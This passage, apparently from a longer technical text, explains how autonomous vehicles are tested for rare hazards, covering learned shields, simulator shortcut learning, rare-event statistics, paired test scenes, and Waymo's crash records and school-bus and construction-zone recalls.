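Shperberg and colleagues avoided the problem with a learned shield, which records the situations and actions that have led to catastrophe in a table and blocks those actions when the same situations recur. With the shield, PPO never repeated a mistake and quickly found the best policy. Ten agents sharing one table found that policy about ten times as fast as agents with separate tables.

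The method adds each entry only after a catastrophe has occurred. The grid had about 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements of lava, too many for the agents to learn them all this way. A real car can't be allowed to learn about children by hitting them, so its first collision has to happen in simulation, and the shield then covers only the hazards that the simulator includes.

A real robot also never meets exactly the same situation twice. A neural network could extend the table to similar situations, but it might block safe actions or allow a known mistake.

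The shield also has to block the right action. In the grid world, the agent received a signal identifying the catastrophic action. On the road, a car travelling at 25 km/h cannot stop for a child 3 metres ahead, so blocking its last action would achieve nothing. The shield would have to prevent the car from approaching the van at that speed.

### Naming the hazard and the reason

A recorded drive shows that the driver slowed down but not why. A network trained on it may learn to slow down for a hidden crossing, or for a tree that happened to be nearby. Some teams therefore add written explanations to the data. PR-Reasoner, described earlier, trains a model to produce such explanations itself.

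*HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) gives the explanations to a separate planner. A vision-language model examines the car's recent movements and images from eight cameras. It describes any unusual hazards in each direction, rates the risk, recommends a manoeuvre and gives a reason. Another program converts this text into numbers, which the planner combines with the images and the car's movements and route.

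On the validation scenes from Waymo's dataset, HERMES scored 6.81 with the text and 6.21 without it. The text recommends a manoeuvre as well as describing the hazard, so the gain may come partly from the advice. People had also checked the text for these scenes, which would not happen on the road. Removing the car's recent movements lowered the score more, to 5.51.

HERMES also outscored four other systems on the official test, where nobody had checked the text. It scored 7.39, compared with 7.17 for the next best, and led in every category except cyclists. Xu and colleagues list systems with scores of up to 7.99, but these may not be comparable with the HERMES results, because AutoVLA, one of the four, scores 7.56 in their list and 6.94 in the HERMES comparison.

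These tests were all open-loop, so they do not show whether HERMES would avoid a collision. The researchers also prepared the text in advance. In a moving car, the planner would have to wait for the vision-language model or act on an old description. HERMES limits the influence of the text on its plan in case the text is wrong.

Written reasons can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. For *UniUGP* (2025), a vision-language model wrote the reasoning with access to the car's future path, and people then corrected it. A model given a path on which the car slows down can give a plausible but wrong reason, such as a pedestrian on the pavement, when the driver was slowing for a traffic light.

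### Did the robot learn the hazard or the simulator?

If every child in the training data comes from a simulator and most of the empty streets are real, a network can score well by detecting the simulator's unnaturally smooth road surface, without learning anything about children. Generated camera views could cause the same problem if they appear only in dangerous scenes.

A team can check for this by testing the network on simulated and real scenes, each with and without a hazard. In the real scenes, the hazard can be a child-sized dummy on a test track. The table shows invented alarm rates for two networks.

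| Scene | Network that learned the hazard | Network that learned the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with a child | 95% | 95% |
| Simulated, nobody there | 2% | 90% |
| Real, with a dummy | 90% | 5% |
| Real, nobody there | 1% | 1% |

Both networks would get the same excellent score on a test that used only simulated children and real empty streets. The simulated scenes should come in pairs that are identical except for the child, and the real scenes should show the same stretch of track with and without the dummy. Otherwise, the network might be responding to some other difference between the scenes.

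Attention maps, which show the parts of an image that a network weighted most, are a less reliable check. When Goldshmidt and colleagues tested Nexar's model, the map's peak fell on the marked danger in only 52.4% of clips, even though the model detected most collisions. A peak in the wrong place is a reason to investigate but does not prove that the network used the wrong cue.

If the network fails the paired test, the team should use the same simulator to produce harmless scenes and add real hazard scenes where it can. Once simulated scenes are as likely to be harmless as real ones, the smooth road surface no longer helps the network predict danger. The team should then repeat the test with a different simulator, in case the network relies on another cue specific to the first.

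## Testing for events too rare to wait for

A network that brakes for a dummy on a test track may still fail once in ten million miles of traffic. No track test is long enough to reveal a rate that low, and waiting for failures on public roads is slow and endangers people. Developers can also simulate the failures, search for them or extrapolate from near misses, but each method supports a different kind of claim.

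### Counting miles

If a fleet averages r serious crashes per mile and the crashes are independent, its chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A fleet that has driven n miles without a serious crash can therefore claim with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 3/n. To show at that confidence that its rate is below 1 per 100 million miles, it has to drive about 300 million miles without a serious crash.

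When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation of Waymo in October 2025, it said the company was driving about two million miles a week. At that pace, 300 million miles would take almost three years. One crash would raise the required distance to about 474 million miles, and two to about 630 million.

Showing that a robot is better than people takes much longer if the difference is small. Suppose human drivers have one crash of some type per 100 million miles and the robot has 20% fewer. The robot would need to drive about 5.4 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing the improvement. With only 2% fewer crashes, it would need about 660 billion. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites a requirement in the hundreds of billions of miles.

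These calculations also assume that the software stays the same. A company that drives two million miles a week and releases new software every month collects fewer than nine million miles on each version. From those miles alone, it can only show that the rate is below about one per three million miles. Miles on earlier versions are some evidence if little has changed, but even a small change can introduce a fault that the earlier driving could not have revealed.

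### Simulating the failures

Simulated miles are cheap, but rare failures are rare in simulation too. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of runs needed to estimate a failure probability μ with a relative error of ε:

N > (1 − μ) / (με²)

Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million failure with an error of 10% would take about 100 million simulated runs, of which about 100 would end in failure. If each run simulated 20 seconds of driving in real time, they would take 63 years on one computer, or 23 days on a thousand. A one-in-a-billion failure would need a thousand times as many runs for the same error.

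Importance sampling reduces the number by simulating dangerous scenes more often and weighting the results, as a planner does with possible futures. A tester also has to find out which scenes are dangerous for this particular robot. Corso and colleagues train a neural network to do that:

1. The network chooses the disturbances at each moment of a run. In a driving test, these could be a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors.
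2. The software treats a fixed share of the worst runs as failures, even if none of them ends in a crash.
3. The network learns to produce more runs like those, and the software tightens its definition of failure until only real failures count.
4. The software uses the importance weights to correct for the altered frequencies, then averages the results.

They tested this on a pole-balancing task rather than a car, and it was more accurate than plain simulation with fewer runs.

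Xu and colleagues use a similar method. In one test, an agent crossed a small grid where lava could appear, and failed about 4 times in 1,000. Their method reached a stable estimate after 552 attempts on average, compared with 19,306 for plain simulation, and its estimates varied about half as much between repetitions. By the formula above, plain simulation would have needed at least 70,000 attempts to be that consistent, more than 100 times as many as their method used.

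In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues applied the idea to traffic. They removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones, so that simulated drivers learned when a dangerous manoeuvre was most likely to expose a weakness. They then tested a real automated car on physical tracks, adding simulated traffic to what it perceived. Testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic, so a test that needed 100 million runs would need only 1,000 to 100,000.

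All three methods estimate how often the robot fails in the simulator, given the frequencies the tester assumed. Suppose a team finds that its car hits 1 in 1,000 of the simulated children who run out from behind vans. If the team assumes that a child runs out once every 100,000 km, it will report one collision per 100 million km. If children actually run out three times as often, the true rate is three times as high, and more simulation won't correct the mistake. The estimate will also be too low if the simulated lidar detects dark clothing more reliably than the real one.

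Importance sampling can also miss a whole type of failure. If a car hits both children and fallen loads, but the network only learns to generate scenarios with children, the estimate will leave out the fallen loads and may still look precise. Corso and colleagues reduce this risk by training several networks that can specialise in different failures. Testers can also draw some runs at their natural frequencies. If they draw a tenth of the runs this way, no run can have a weight above 10, so one surprising failure can't dominate the estimate. But these ordinary runs will seldom contain a one-in-a-million failure that the networks have overlooked.

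### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for ways to make the robot fail but does not estimate how often it fails. A learning program controls the disturbances. It gets a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for using unlikely disturbances, so it searches for the most probable way to cause a failure. For example, a crash with a pedestrian who hesitates and then walks on scores higher than a crash with one who sprints into the road just as two sensors fail.

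Each failure the search finds proves that the robot can fail in the simulator and gives engineers something specific to fix. Finding none proves little, because the search may have been too short or started in the wrong place. Corso and colleagues point out that these searches can also settle on a single type of failure and leave the rest unexplored. Engineers can fix that type and search again, but they still won't know how much risk remains.

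The assumed frequencies matter less here because the search uses them only to rank failures. Even if every estimate of how often people run into the road were ten times too low, the search would probably still find many of the same crashes.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are common enough to count in real traffic. Engineers can extrapolate from them to crashes using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to estimate things like the height of a once-a-century flood.

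For each encounter with a pedestrian, a team could measure the time between one of them leaving the point where their paths crossed and the other reaching it. A gap of zero is a collision. Suppose the gap is less than one second in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. The team fits a curve to those near misses and extends it to zero:

P(crash) = P(near miss) × (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here u is the one-second threshold, and σ describes how quickly near misses get rarer as the gap shrinks. The shape parameter ξ determines whether that decline speeds up or slows down as the gap nears zero. The table shows the estimate for σ = 0.15 seconds.

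| Shape (ξ) | Estimated chance of a crash per encounter |
|---|---|
| −0.15 | None |
| −0.1 | 1 in 59 million |
| 0 (the limit of the formula) | 1 in 790,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 165,000 |

With 100 near misses, the typical error in ξ is about 0.1. A team that watched 100,000 encounters might therefore be unable to tell a crash rate of 1 in 165,000 from one of 1 in 59 million. With 10,000 near misses, the error would shrink to about 0.01.

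This method needs neither a simulator nor assumed frequencies, but it assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. That assumption is plausible for a car that sometimes brakes a little late. It fails for a car that brakes perfectly for every child it detects but occasionally doesn't detect one, because the car's near misses provide no information about the children it fails to detect.

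### Comparing with an attentive driver

A developer can also ask whether a good human driver would have avoided a particular crash. Waymo's NIEON model estimates when an attentive driver would realise that something unexpected was happening, then simulates the driver's braking or steering. In reconstructed fatal crashes, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo's software avoided 75% of collisions and the NIEON model avoided 62.5%.

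The model is a tougher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone. Comparing against it also gives engineers information from every conflict they can reconstruct, so they don't have to wait for enough crashes to calculate a rate.

One objection to comparing an automated car with a modelled human driver is that the result depends heavily on the assumed response time. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h when a child appears 15 metres ahead, and the driver brakes at 7 m/s². A driver who starts braking after 0.5 seconds stops in time. One who takes 0.8 seconds hits the child at 22 km/h, and one who takes 1.2 seconds does so at 36 km/h. An automated car that hit the child at 20 km/h would look worse or better than a human depending on which response time the modeller chose. Waymo also develops the model and runs the comparison, so it should publish results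 for a range of response times.

A more serious objection is that the model can't show whether a careful driver would have slowed down before the conflict began. Waymo's newer model may solve this problem. But neither model helps much with mistakes an attentive person would hardly ever make, such as pulling over with an injured woman under the car.

The model also doesn't produce a crash rate. Waymo explains on its safety page that nobody knows how many miles attentive drivers cover or how often they crash, because people are not always attentive. The comparison can therefore show how well a car responds to a given conflict, but not how many conflicts it gets into.

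### A test with harmless twins

Tests made up entirely of hazards reward a robot for always stopping, a weakness of several household benchmarks. The US braking standard includes two checks for false braking, but it doesn't pair them with matching hazards. A better test of vigilance would work like this:

1. Testers create 300 pairs of scenes. In one scene of each pair, a child runs out from behind a parked van. Its twin has the same van, street and light, but a plastic bag blows out or the child stays on the pavement.
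2. They scatter the 600 scenes at random through 100,000 ordinary passes of parked vehicles, mostly in simulation, and repeat some of them on a track with a dummy.
3. They run the same pairs again in one continuous block.
4. They record misses, false alarms, response times and the time added to ordinary trips.

Testers use the twin tests to check whether the robot recognises the child or merely reacts to vans. Because they chose those tests to be confusing, they use the ordinary passes to measure how often it raises an alarm in daily use.

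Scattering the hazards matters for any part of the system that changes with experience, such as an alarm threshold that rises after uneventful trips or a remote worker who has approved 200 requests in a row. It doesn't affect a detector that judges each image separately. If misses are more common in the long runs than in the continuous block, some part of the system shows something like the low-prevalence effect.

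Testers should measure response time from when the child first becomes visible, and record separately whether the robot had already slowed for the van. Otherwise, a robot that anticipated the danger and braked gently could score worse than one that drove fast and braked hard.

The table shows invented results for three cars.

| Result | Car A | Car B | Car that stops at every van |
|---|---|---|---|
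| Children missed, of 300 | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| Harmless twins that raised an alarm, of 300 | 3 | 12 | 300 |
| Alarms in 100,000 ordinary passes | 20 | 150 | 100,000 |
| Median response time | 0.45 s | 0.30 s | Already stopped |
| Time added to ordinary trips | 1% | 3% | 90% |

To choose between cars A and B, the team has to convert these results to realistic conditions. Suppose that a child runs out in 1 of every 100,000 passes, a miss does 10,000 units of harm and a false alarm does 1 unit. Over ten million passes, car A's misses and false alarms would do 102,000 units of harm and car B's would do 35,000, so car B looks much better.

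Now suppose that each pass normally takes five seconds and that ten seconds of delay are as bad as one false alarm. Delay adds 50,000 units for car A and 150,000 for car B, so car A has the better (lower) total, 152,000 against 185,000. A team that looked only at misses and false alarms would not have noticed the problem with car B. The best solution might be to make car B slow down only where children are likely.

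The number of scenes limits what the test can prove. If a car missed none of the 300 children, the same rule of 3/n would put its miss rate below 1%, but only for children like those in the test. Small differences between cars can also be luck. Suppose one car misses six children that another detects, and the other misses one that the first detects. Two equally good cars that differed on seven children would split at least that unevenly about one time in eight.

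### Learning only the known tests

A company that knows the test scenes can adjust its software until it passes them. The car in the earlier example was designed for a child dummy moving at 5 km/h, but a child running at twice that speed could still get in front of it.

Repeated attempts can also produce a pass by luck. A car with a true miss rate of 2% has about a 5% chance of detecting all 150 children in a test. If the company tests 20 versions with that miss rate, and their results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. Anyone who saw only that score would wrongly conclude that the miss rate was below 2%.

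Testers can keep some scenes secret and limit how often a company may attempt them. They should also keep making new ones by changing the child's speed, the type of vehicle or the place where the child emerges. If a car detects 99% of the children in the published scenes but only 90% in new ones of similar difficulty, its system has been partly fitted to the published scenes. Road incidents are a good source of new scenes, although each becomes a known test once engineers start working on a fix.

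### What robotaxi crash records show

Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, far more than any track test could cover. Waymo compares their crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for where in each city its cars drive. The intervals in the table are exact Poisson intervals for Waymo's counts and don't account for uncertainty in the human figures.

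| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 156 | About 863 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 66 | 371 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Pedestrian injured | 6 | 81 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 50 | 94% | 83% to 99% |

Waymo's September update raised the totals to 271 million miles and 841 fewer injury crashes, still an 82% reduction, according to Loupia (2026) in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

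TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study with a similar result. Over roughly 50 million miles, the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate is based on only about 64 crashes, so allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from 60% to 76%.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer ordinary crashes than human drivers do on the same kinds of street. Of the 863 expected injury crashes, about 340 were crashes between vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 13 of that type. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 73 injury crashes against an expected 139. These counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

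The totals are much weaker evidence about rare hazards. Suppose an unusual hazard causes one injury crash per 100 million miles among human drivers, and ten times as many among Waymo's cars. Over 220.6 million miles, Waymo's cars would have about 22 such crashes instead of two. The overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to about 80%, a change within the margin of error.

Results for single cities can look better than they are. Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta or Austin, and reports a 100% reduction in both. But a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 29% chance of no such crashes in Atlanta's 5.4 million miles, and a 7% chance in Austin's 15.8 million. Deaths are even rarer, so no fatal crashes in 271 million miles would show only that a fleet's rate was below 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the US average for all driving.

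The comparison's human figures also exclude freeways and don't account for the time of day. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). To match police data, Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car touched nothing, so the comparison would not count a crash between two other cars caused by a Waymo car braking for no reason. It also doesn't count dangerous mistakes that hurt nobody.

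### The school-bus recall

In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. US drivers must normally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes judged that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

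Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. The company sent corrected software to its cars between November 5 and 17, and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo considered the fix sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

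Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but that was before the faulty release, so those miles could not have revealed the problem. A test that ended when the car stopped would have missed it too. To catch it, testers would have had to keep the simulated bus waiting with its stop arm out, and also test a scene in which the car really was blocking a bus and should move.

The violations continued after the fix. The Robot Report describes a letter in which Austin's school district counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo told the district that updated software would solve the problem. By mid-January the count was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and the district again asked Waymo to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school.

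At least one later case had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on January 12. The car asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The software fix could not have prevented the worker's mistake, so a test of vigilance has to include the people a robot asks for help.

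On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said its fix was complete. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

NHTSA can open a query without having found that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) notes that the agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't compare the incident rates before and after the fix. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

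Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened between mid-November and March. Waymo's record since then would also be meaningful, because the 12 citations came within about seven weeks, and at that rate it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November. But a citation requires somebody to record the violation and issue a ticket, so a lack of citations doesn't prove that no car illegally passed a bus.

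### Construction zones and events that cluster

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, EVwire reports, and its cars faced hazards there that one could learn little about from their record on city streets. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way.

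Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second problem is a failure of attention, which a test with one hazard at a time would miss. To catch it, testers would need scenes in which avoiding one hazard, such as a slow lorry, takes the car towards another, such as a closed lane.

After the Bay Area events, Waymo restricted freeway driving across its fleet. On June 8, it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, and on June 16 it began installing new software. The update improves recognition of construction zones, gives them more priority and slows the car when it might be in one. Waymo started to resume freeway driving on June 25.

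Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days, because cars with the same software met similar closures and made the same mistake. The arithmetic at the start of this section treats events as independent. When events cluster like this, 13 of them provide little more information than three independent ones, and the usual confidence intervals are too narrow. A fleet can also go millions of miles without an event and then have seven in a day.

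A robot can also respond in the right way but too weakly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that might detect a flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slow down without stopping. These cars would have passed a test that counted any braking as a success.

### Catching a bad release early

Companies can limit the harm from such faults by giving new software to part of the fleet first, but a fault can then take a long time to appear. The 12 school-bus citations amount to about one per 1.2 million miles. At two million miles a week, the whole fleet would receive its first citation after about four days on average, while a tenth of the fleet would take about six weeks.

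Monitoring would be quicker if the company counted every school bus its cars met and checked how the car behaved each time, instead of waiting for a ticket. It could do the same for closed ramps, flooded lanes and gaps beside parked vans. This would show within days whether a new release had changed how the cars respond to familiar signs of danger, even if no child stepped out. For hazards the fleet meets only once in 100 million miles, the company would still have to rely on simulation, staged tests and the accuracy of its estimates of how often those hazards occur.
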